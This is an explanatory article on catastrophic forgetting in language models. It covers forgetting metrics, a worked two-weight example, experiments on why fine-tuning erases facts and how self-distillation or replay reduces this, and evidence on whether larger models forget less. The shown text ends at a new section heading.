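# Catastrophic forgetting in language models, and whether benchmarks test it over realistic time spans

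## How language models are updated and how forgetting is scored

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier performance that occurs when a neural network trains on later data. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chat assistants, are prone to it. When a developer trains such a model further, on last year's news or a firm's legal documents, the model usually gets better at the new material and may get worse at things it could do before. How much worse it appears to get depends a good deal on how researchers measure forgetting. They use several scores, some under the same name, and test on material ranging from image collections split into a series of small artificial tasks to web text gathered month by month over a decade.

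### What training does to a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model splits a passage of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses such a calculation to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Large models have billions of parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions. Information about a fact is spread over many parameters, and each of those also affects many unrelated predictions.

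Training is the process that sets these numbers. It needs a loss, which is a number that is high when the predictions are poor. For each parameter one can work out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

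The learning rate sets the size of the step. The computer then repeats the procedure with the next batch of examples, many thousands of times for a large model. Each step uses only the examples in the current batch, so if last year's examples are not in it, nothing in the formula preserves what the model learned from them.

A language model normally trains in stages, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss for each. In the first stage, pretraining, the model trains on an enormous body of raw text. The loss is the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of this average, where lower is better. A model that always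 gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Continued pretraining repeats the same procedure later on more raw text.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers address this by collecting inputs paired with the answers they want and training the model to make those answers more probable. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but counts only the answer, given the input. The dataset is far smaller than in pretraining and often comes from a single field.

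In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which one they would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers. Proximal policy optimisation, a common version, keeps each update small by limiting how much a large change in an answer's probability can improve the training objective. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

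All of these stages adjust parameters that earlier stages set, unless the developer freezes some of them or adds new ones, so each stage can damage what the model learned before. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of forgetting in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*. Vertical forgetting is the loss of general ability as a model passes from broad pretraining to narrow specialist training. Horizontal forgetting is the loss of ability over a long series of updates as new data arrive. The time span of a test matters mostly for horizontal forgetting.

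### Why a finished model goes out of date

Developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once it is finished, but the world described in its training text keeps changing. Officials leave office, software libraries rename their functions, new topics appear, and web pages take on new formats. This is called temporal drift. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built *TiC-LM*, a benchmark (a standard test), from monthly web archives between May 2013 and July 2024. They start from the observation that models do worse on text from after their training data cutoff.

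Developers can replace an outdated model by collecting all the data again and training a new one from scratch, but this is too expensive to do every month. The old data may also no longer be available because of privacy rules or expired permissions. Developers can instead give the model current documents when it is used, which helps with single facts but leaves its parameters unchanged.

Continual learning is an attempt to improve on this by training or adapting a model on data that arrive in sequence, without starting again from scratch. Chen and colleagues define its goal as finding the parameters that minimize the total loss over data sets 1 to T. But when data set 5 arrives, the learner can compute the loss on that data set and has little or no access to the previous four. Many methods address this with replay, which means mixing some earlier data into the training on new data.

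Updating a model involves a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry never changes an old one, but it cannot generalise to an input it has never stored. An ordinary neural network generalises well but constantly disrupts what it learned before. Protecting old knowledge too strongly can stop a model from learning new material. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) call this failure intransigence in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, and they argue that any method should be scored on it as well as on forgetting.

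The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989, when they were using small neural networks as models of human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the decade of work that followed, describes their best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none right. People also forget when new material competes with old, but gradually. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first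 pairs faded slowly. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" to mark that difference. French adds that most people in the field had known that new learning interferes with old but had assumed the effect was mild.

### The accuracy matrix

McCloskey and Cohen needed only one number, the score on the old sums. A longer sequence of data sets gives many more scores, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the method of recording them that most later work uses. They complained that earlier papers mostly reported a single average over all tasks. In their method, researchers keep a separate test for each data set and run all the tests each time the model finishes training on one of the data sets, including the tests for data sets it has not trained on yet. The results form a square table, the accuracy matrix, in which R(i,j) is the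 score on data set j after training on data set i.

In an invented example, a developer updates a language model on text from 2022, then 2023, then 2024, and after each update tests it on four-option multiple-choice questions about all three years. The entries are percentages of correct answers.

| | 2022 questions | 2023 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on 2022 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
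| After training on 2023 | 78 | 88 | 45 |
| After training on 2024 | 70 | 80 | 91 |

The diagonal entries (90, 88, 91) are scores on material the model has just trained on, so they reflect plasticity. Entries below the diagonal are scores on older material and reflect stability. Entries above it are scores on years the model has not yet trained on. Down the first column, the score on the 2022 questions falls from 90 to 78 to 70.

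### Summary scores and their clashing names

To rank many methods, researchers reduce each matrix to summary scores. Average final accuracy is the mean of the last row, which records the model's performance after the final update. It does not distinguish a model that learned a subject and then forgot it from one that never learned it.

To compute average forgetting, Chaudhry and colleagues take the model's best score on each earlier data set before the last update, subtract its final score on that data set, and average the differences. A higher value means more forgetting. Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh use the same formula in CL-Gym, a software library for experiments of this kind, and call it average maximum forgetting.

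Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already defined a similar score, backward transfer, which is the final score on each earlier data set minus the score right after training on it, averaged over those data sets. Forgetting makes this score negative, and a positive value means that later training helped with earlier material. The two scores also differ in size when performance on old material rises before it falls. In an example by Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a first task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages, a drop of 0.3 from the peak but only 0.2 from the starting point. Li and colleagues found that a model's score on Wikipedia facts from a given month could peak years after the model had trained on that month's web archive.

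"Backward transfer" also has a second meaning. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a test built on ten years of dated photographs, uses the name for the plain mean of all entries below the diagonal, and TiC-LM (Li and colleagues) follows the same pattern. This mean measures the level of performance, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's score measures a change in performance. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) keeps the subtraction but averages it over every stage of training, not just the last.

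Forward transfer also has more than one definition. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the score on the next data set just before training on it, minus the score of an untrained, randomly initialised network. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the subtraction and took the mean of all entries above the diagonal, and CLEAR and TiC-LM use the same method. Lin and colleagues also report the mean of only the entries just above the diagonal, which are the scores on the period right after the one just trained on.

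The table below applies these definitions to the invented matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer is calculated on the assumption that an untrained network gets 25% by guessing among four options.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average final accuracy | (70 + 80 + 91) / 3 | 80.3 |
| Mean of the diagonal | (90 + 88 + 91) / 3 | 89.7 |
| Average forgetting | ((90 − 70) + (88 − 80)) / 2 | 14 |
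| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | ((70 − 90) + (80 − 88)) / 2 | −14 |
| Backward transfer, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | ((78 − 90) + (70 − 90) + (80 − 88)) / 3 | −13.3 |
| Backward transfer, CLEAR and TiC-LM pattern | (78 + 70 + 80) / 3 | 76 |
| Forward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | ((40 − 25) + (45 − 25)) / 2 | 17.5 |
| Forward transfer, mean above the diagonal | (40 + 30 + 45) / 3 | 38.3 |

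This model's backward transfer is −14 or 76, depending on the formula, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers calculate them the same way.

The choice of score also affects how good the model looks. On the diagonal, its accuracy is close to 90% on whatever it has just been trained on, which is excellent. Its average final accuracy of 80.3% is respectable. Its average forgetting of 14 points sounds worrying, and that average combines a 20-point loss on the 2022 questions with a loss of only 8 points on the 2023 questions. The mean above the diagonal is 38.3%, not far above guessing, so a developer who must keep the model in service for a year without updates would consider it poor.

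A forgetting score alone can favour a bad model. A model that learned to answer 60% of each year's questions correctly and stayed at 60% would have zero forgetting, but after the last update it would be worse on every year than the model in the table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a real case. They used a sequence of 20 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle, and trained a separate small network for each task. Training on one task could not affect the others, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 56%. A single network with its own input layer for each task had slightly negative backward transfer (−0.02) but reached 76% average accuracy.

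Combining the measures into a single score does not settle which method is better either, because the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues combined accuracy, transfer, memory use and computation into one overall score and tested it on 100 classes of small photographs that arrived ten classes at a time. Plain further training, with early stopping as its only safeguard against forgetting, had a stage-averaged accuracy of 38%, compared with 72% for retraining from scratch on all data so far. With equal weights on the seven criteria, plain training scored slightly higher, 0.514 to 0.513, because it uses so little memory and computation. With 40% of the weight on accuracy, retraining led by 0.622 to 0.553. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues present the overall score as optional.

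### Regret against a retrained reference model

Every score so far either compares the model with itself at another time or involves no comparison, so none of them measures how well any model could have done. The 2022 questions might be harder than the 2024 questions, in which case differences between columns have little to do with learning.

Li and colleagues deal with this by training a reference model from scratch on data from all months. They subtract its score, column by column, from that of the continually trained model and call the difference regret. Their scores are perplexities on a logarithmic scale, so positive regret means that the continual model is worse. For accuracies, one subtracts the continual model's score from the reference model's, so that positive still means worse. The summary scores are then the means of the regret matrix along, below and above the diagonal, as before.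 Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence similarly, but only for the newest data set, as the accuracy of a model trained on everything so far minus the accuracy of the continual learner.

The last row of the invented matrix is 70, 80 and 91. If a model trained on all three years together scores 88, 89 and 92, the continual model falls short by 18, 9 and 1, and it has a real problem with old material. If the retrained model instead scores 74, 83 and 92, perhaps because much of the 2022 text contradicts later text and lowers the scores of any model trained on all of it, the shortfalls shrink to 4, 3 and 1. Average forgetting is 14 in both cases, but in the second case most of it would also have occurred with full retraining.

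In one run, Li and colleagues updated a 3-billion-parameter model month after month without replay or any other method to reduce forgetting. Its regret differed across the three regions of the matrix, with a mean of 0.082 on months earlier than the latest update, −0.011 on the month just learned and 0.145 on months still to come. Regret is on a log scale, so these values mean that perplexity was about 9% worse than the reference's on old text, 1% better on current text and 16% worse on future text.

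The negative figure also shows a weakness of regret, which is that it depends on how much the reference is trained. This run had trained on 440 billion tokens by its end, twice as many as the reference. When Li and colleagues gave the same method 220 billion tokens, its regret on the current month was 0.027, so it no longer beat the reference. Any regret figure should be reported with both training budgets.

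### What these scores cannot show

Every entry in a region of the matrix counts equally, so a point lost on questions from 2022 lowers the score by the same amount whatever the questions were about. A model that names an official's successor instead of the person who held office in 2022 loses points but may be more useful, while a model that loses the same points on arithmetic is simply worse. Lin and colleagues remark that performance on an outdated task may matter less than accuracy on the current one. Li and colleagues have evidence that the value of retaining old material depends on the subject. When they gave every past month an equal share in each update, their models became better at predicting the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates back to the 1990s, and worse at predicting that of PyTorch, a library from 2016. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch.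 The matrix can't determine which of its cells are worth preserving, so researchers have to decide, and few papers explain how they did.

A score can also fall because the test gets harder. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a common set-up in which a model learns handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. After the first stage it chooses between two answers, so a blind guess is right half the time. After the fifth it must choose among ten, unless the tester tells it which pair to consider. Its score on 0 and 1 will probably fall even if it distinguishes those two digits as well as ever. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) argues for this reason that average forgetting misrepresents how a model responds to new data, and proposes scores that account for the rising difficulty. This objection applies less to dated text, where the number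 of possible answers does not normally grow with each update.

For language models, the most important distinction is between losing knowledge and answering differently. Accuracy tests can miss it because they record only whether an answer is right or wrong. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four possible answers. After further training, one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.49. Another gives the correct answer 0.05 and a wrong one 0.70. Both count as wrong, so their accuracy matrices can be identical, even though the first model nearly chose the correct answer. Anwar and colleagues suggest a finer score, which is 1 plus the probability of the correct answer minus the highest probability given to any answer. The first model scores 0.99 and the second 0.35. In their image experiments, classes on which accuracy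 had fallen to zero still differed widely on this score, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.32 and 0.50.

French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg measured the time a network needed to relearn material it appeared to have lost, a method borrowed from Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century studies of memory. The network often relearned the material very quickly, which suggests that much of the first training remained. Later work found that more is lost in some cases. Researchers now speak of suppression when a model stops showing an ability but still holds its basis, and of erasure when the basis is gone. A drop in score from 90 to 70 could reflect either.

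Perplexity is similarly ambiguous because it measures how well a model predicts every token, including the layout and stock phrases of old web pages as well as the facts in them. To focus on the facts, Li and colleagues also measured perplexity on only the proper nouns in Wikipedia articles. On that test, models trained without replay still did well on old material, even though they had clearly become worse at predicting old web text in general. Some of the apparent forgetting was probably a loss of familiarity with dated formats. Li and colleagues offer this only as one possible reading, because the models could also have relearned the same facts from later web pages.

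A last limit is that the standard matrix has only one row per data set, so it leaves out changes in performance between those tests. Anwar and colleagues cite work by De Lange and colleagues, who tested networks at every training step and found a sharp, temporary drop in old performance right after a new task begins. Scores taken at the end of the task miss this drop. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allowed for more frequent testing from the start, with as many extra rows as needed, up to one after every training example. But the added testing soon takes a lot of computation with large models and many test sets.

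## Why learning something new damages something old

A single training step on new data changes a model's loss on old data, and a short calculation gives the direction and rough size of the change. This calculation applies to any neural network. Explaining why a language model loses some facts and keeps others also requires knowing which new material disturbs the parameters that old material depends on, and how much capacity the model has left.

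### What one step does to the old loss

Suppose a model has finished training on old data and the next step uses only new data. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data, g_old the gradient of the loss on the old data at the same parameters, and η the learning rate. The step changes the parameters by −η × g_new. A standard approximation from calculus, the Taylor expansion, gives the effect on the old loss:

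change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_new · H g_new)

The gradient term, −η (g_old · g_new), contains a dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly similar directions, the dot product is positive and this term lowers the old loss, which is how training on one subject can help with another. The term raises the old loss if they point in broadly opposite directions. In the curvature term, H is a table of how fast the old gradient changes as the parameters change. This term is large when training on the new data moves the parameters in a direction where the old loss curves steeply upwards.

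A model that has fully learned the old data is at a minimum of the old loss. The old gradient is zero there, so the gradient term vanishes whatever the new data are. The curvature term remains, and it cannot be negative at a minimum. A small step on new data can therefore raise the old loss or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

The harm from one step is tiny because η² is tiny. But harm grows with the square of the distance, so ten steps in the same direction do about a hundred times the harm of one. From the second step on, the gradient term contributes too, because the parameters have left the lowest point of the old loss and the loss now slopes upwards in the direction of travel.

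Large language models usually stop pretraining well before their loss reaches a minimum. The gradient term can therefore raise or lower the loss on old data, so further training sometimes improves old scores.

Developers can reduce the curvature term by changing how they pretrain. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a training method that favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, so that small changes to the finished model raise its loss less. The resulting models had a pretraining loss similar to or worse than that of models trained with AdamW, the usual training algorithm. After fine-tuning, however, they had a better trade-off between the loss on new data and the loss on old data, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models.

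Learning rates also affect forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models to the same loss on English text, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish text. The models forgot least when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning. Earlier work had linked high learning rates in pretraining to flatter regions of the loss landscape.

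The approximation is reliable only near the starting point. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested a closely related approximation on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 64 protected facts, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. They estimated how small changes to the parameters would affect each margin. At their standard learning rate, these estimates correlated with the measured effects of new changes at 0.974 to 0.998.

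Even so, five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on these estimates failed, although the training runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times as large as the largest change on which they had tested the estimates. Their upper bound on the chance that a fact's margin drops to near zero held in all 112 test conditions, but it covered only facts whose sensitivity to nudges changed little during the run compared with their margin. When they left the change in sensitivity out of the calculation, the bound failed in 14 conditions.

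### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. It multiplies each weight by its corresponding input and adds the results. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the target is 1. Weights of (1, 0) give 1, so the model starts with no error on A.

In task B the input is (1, 1) and the target is 0. The model outputs 1, so the error is 1. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the input, or (2, 2). With a learning rate of 0.25, one step moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5), and the model now gives the correct output of 0 for B. But its output for A has dropped to 0.5, so A's squared error has risen from 0 to 0.25. The curvature term gives the same increase. The only non-zero entry in H is a 2 for the first weight, so the term is ½ × 0.25² × (2 × 2 × 2) = 0.25.

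Weights of (1, −1) solve both tasks, so the forgetting was avoidable. Training on B alone cannot reach those weights, because B's gradient is always a multiple of its input, (1, 1), and every step changes both weights by the same amount. A lower learning rate takes more steps but still ends at (0.5, −0.5).

Marek and colleagues found that, below a certain learning rate, lowering it further increased the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting in their language models.

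Going back to A between steps on B solves the problem. Correcting A restores the first weight and leaves the second alone, which gives (1, −0.5). Correcting B then gives (0.75, −0.75). Each round halves the error on A that remains after correcting B, and the weights approach (1, −1).

Now change B's input to (0, 1) and its target to −1, so that there is still something to learn. Training on B moves only the second weight and ends at (1, −1). A's output stays at 1 throughout. In general, a step on B changes A's output by

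−2η × (B's error) × (dot product of the two inputs)

The dot product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1, and that of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0. The model has spare capacity, and the forgetting in the original example therefore comes entirely from overlap between the inputs.

A model can also run out of capacity. Suppose a third task, with input (0, 1) and target 1, is added to A and the original B. A and the new task together require weights of (1, 1), which give 2 on B instead of 0, so no training method can satisfy all three.

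### Three accounts of lost facts

A language model with billions of weights could lose facts for either reason, or for a different one. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it makes it give wrong answers about facts it previously got right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and compared three explanations for it.

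According to the capacity account, new facts compete with old ones for limited storage and push some of them out. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and spread widely. According to the imitation account, fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it knows nothing about, so the model may learn to produce answers without drawing on what it knows. Any set of facts the model doesn't know should then do similar harm. According to the interference account, new facts disturb old ones with similar internal representations (the lists of numbers the network turns a name or phrase into). The damage should then concentrate on items that resemble the new ones.

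To prepare the test, Kaplan and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, simple questions from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country. They asked each question 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and they dropped the rest. The training set had 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured forgetting on known facts held out of training.

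In the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell further, from about 64% to 43%, on facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly only some of the time.

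The team taught the model invented places, each with a real country as the answer, to separate the accounts. Some places had name-like labels that recombined pieces of real names, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the range of answers and the training were the same for both kinds of label, and the number of new facts ran from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the invented facts in every case. After it learned a million, its score on held-out facts fell by 39 points with the name-like labels and by no more than about 4 with the identifiers.

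Intermediate kinds of label did intermediate damage. Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured how similar the model's representations of each kind of label were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of label.

| Label of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
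|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced by identifier pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Simple versions of the capacity and imitation accounts both predict that equal numbers of unknown facts cause equal damage, but the experiment contradicts this. The interference account predicts the observed order.

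Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula for forgetting. They treat the model's factual memory as one large table that pairs each subject's representation with its answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by the strength of the push towards Greece times the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. The two-weight model has the same structure. The risk of forgetting a fact rises with the learning rate, the number of new facts and their average squared overlap with it, and falls with the fact's margin. The derivation assumes that representations stay fixed during fine-tuning, but the team's measurements show them drifting. The formula therefore predicts how the conditions rank but not how much is forgotten.

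The imitation account is still possible. Every random identifier began with the same unusual prefix, so the model could have learned a habit of guessing that applied only to strings like these, without changing how it treated real cities. The intermediate labels make this less likely but don't rule it out, since a habit could also spread gradually to similar-looking names. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the result is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation.

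### What the remedies reveal about the cause

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies, and how each works gives further evidence about the cause. The first is to freeze part of the network. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to the storage of facts.

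The other remedy is self-distillation. The team first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture, adding a penalty when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts correct (%) |
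|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All layers, known facts only | none in training | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model hardly learns any new ones. It still learns the question format, getting 94.6% of the known training facts right. When the team trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 9% and 24% of the unknown facts, with held-out accuracy of 92% and 88% respectively. In these runs, the model forgot more when it learned more new facts, regardless of which parameters were trained. The team remarks in an appendix that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, which contradicts its own results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

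With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost about 2 points on the old ones, which is harder to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. Penalizing weight changes reduced forgetting much less. The best penalty left held-out accuracy at 83%, and stronger settings stopped the model from learning the new facts.

The self-distillation penalty seems to act directly on interference. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the internal representations of held-out places drifted during training on invented facts. The drift levelled off at about 5% when the new places had random identifiers and rose to about 11% when they had name-like labels. Adding self-distillation kept it near 5% even with name-like labels.

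Applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probabilities worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect on forgetting. The likely tokens include the competing answers, such as Greece and Italy for a question about Milan, so keeping their relative probabilities stable protects the old fact.

Fine-tuning data rarely consist of simple questions about capitals, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions with answers. Compared with the highest value in any run, final accuracy on held-out factual questions was 7.4 points lower with standard training, 1.7 lower with self-distillation and 0.9 lower with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between self-distillation and attention-only training is about two questions. Attention-only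 training improved the model's general answers less than the other methods did.

### When a model has no room left

Marek and colleagues show where the capacity account does apply. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on a mix of English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it on Spanish while penalising any change in its predictions on the old kind of text. One version had seen 20 tokens of text per parameter in pretraining, close to the usual ratio for getting the best result from a fixed amount of computation. It improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter. It got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and the strength of the penalty only determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish.

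Further experiments varied the length of pretraining and the size of the model separately. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on the new language but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, the models that were small for their amount of training failed to reach the target even after 100 passes over the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

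Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues cite cases of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such models may therefore be the hardest to update without losing old knowledge.

These findings are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose test needed little storage. Choosing one country out of roughly 200 takes about 8 bits, so a million invented facts need about 8 million bits. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models hold 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be at least 3 billion bits for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The invented facts would use around 0.25% of that. The results with random identifiers show that this model still had enough room for them, but they don't show what would happen in a model that pretraining had filled.

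The remedy proposed by Marek and colleagues also penalises changes in the model's outputs, but on passages that resemble the old training data rather than on the new training examples that Kaplan and colleagues use for self-distillation. The model writes these passages itself before fine-tuning starts. This form of replay needs no stored data, which matters because most developers of downloadable models do not publish their pretraining text.

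In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add numbers modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with plain training, but it could still do all of them when trained with examples it had written itself.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model of about a billion parameters already trained to follow instructions, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model still produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including the start of a medical abstract and a piece of Python code. Penalising the KL divergence on such passages almost eliminated the drop in general-knowledge test scores, and text from another developer's public pretraining data worked equally well. But when they trained the model in the ordinary way to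 predict that substitute text, it forgot more than it did with no protection. They think this is probably because the substitute text was itself new material to learn.

Apart from the Llama experiment, nearly all of this evidence comes from much smaller models, most with up to 46 million parameters. The experiments usually add a single new task, and they infer capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. A long series of updates could use up spare capacity that one update leaves free.

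### Do larger models forget less?

If spare capacity protects old knowledge, larger models should forget less, and the earliest results on pretrained models suggested that they do. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that pretrained models forget less as their size increases. They suggested that this happens because larger models' internal representations of different material are closer to orthogonal. Orthogonal representations have a dot product of zero, as in the version of the two-weight example without forgetting.

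In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from 159 subject areas in turn. Measured by perplexity, the smallest model forgot the most and the largest the least, though the two middle sizes swapped places when the order of the subjects changed. Small models also improved the most, so they had more new skill to lose. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and far more prior training, also forgot less, in line with its size. But the extra training mostly made it worse, and Yıldız and colleagues advise caution about its figures.

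Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of an invented comparison task every 100 batches. Larger models retained more from one appearance of the task to the next. In the neurons most involved in the task, the team measured the similarity between the gradient from the ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. It averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, with large swings from batch to batch, and less than 0.0001 in a model with a billion. For the larger model, the gradient term in the one-step formula is therefore close to zero.

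They also propose a second reason, which they checked in a simplified mathematical model. Once a large model has learned the common material well, that material produces only weak gradients, so it disturbs rare skills less.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report a related effect on plasticity. They trained small image networks on randomly labelled pictures, then on a real task. Narrow networks ended up worse at the real task than networks trained on it from the start, while wide ones caught up. Wide networks also reused fewer of the units that had responded most strongly to the random labels.

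Language models with 100 million to a billion parameters ended with a higher loss on English, at every size, when they started training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish instead of English. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the models that started on English saw more than twice as much of it over the whole run, which may explain some of their advantage.

Larger models can forget more, however, when they are fine-tuned on small datasets. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 1,000 examples of a task such as simplifying text or writing headlines. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and then measured the average score on six general tests. The score fell by 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 14.4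 at 3 billion, 17.1 at 7 billion and 20.9 at 14 billion. The largest model started at 68.3 and ended slightly below the smallest model's starting score of 48.1.

Larger models lost more even as a share of their starting score, with the loss rising from 19% to 31%, so their higher starting scores do not explain the trend. Riemer and colleagues add that the figures in an older fine-tuning study by Luo and colleagues suggest a similar trend.

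Their choice of learning rate may matter a great deal. They chose it in preliminary runs with the 3-billion model and used it for every size. Forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate, so the same rate might have been too high for the larger models, but they did not test this. When they added a moderate KL penalty, the losses from the smallest model to the largest were 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points, with no clear trend.

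*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) also kept the training settings fixed. It compared a wide range of abilities in seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on legal or medical data. It found no consistent effect of model size, and the differences between model families were more systematic than those between sizes. After legal training, the largest model, Qwen 3 Next, improved slightly on a test of general knowledge but lost 16.4% on tests in several languages.

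Riemer and colleagues suspect that the type of update partly explains the conflicting results, since larger models seem to forget less in continued pretraining on large datasets. The amount of earlier training probably matters too. In the experiments of Marek and colleagues, the effect of a model's size depended on how much text it had already been trained on, and the fine-tuning studies did not control for this. A fair test would compare models of several sizes with the same amount of pretraining per parameter and a learning rate tuned for each. Without such a test, a developer cannot rely on size to prevent forgetting and has to measure how much the model forgets after each update.

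## Forgetting as suppressed behaviour and as erased knowledge

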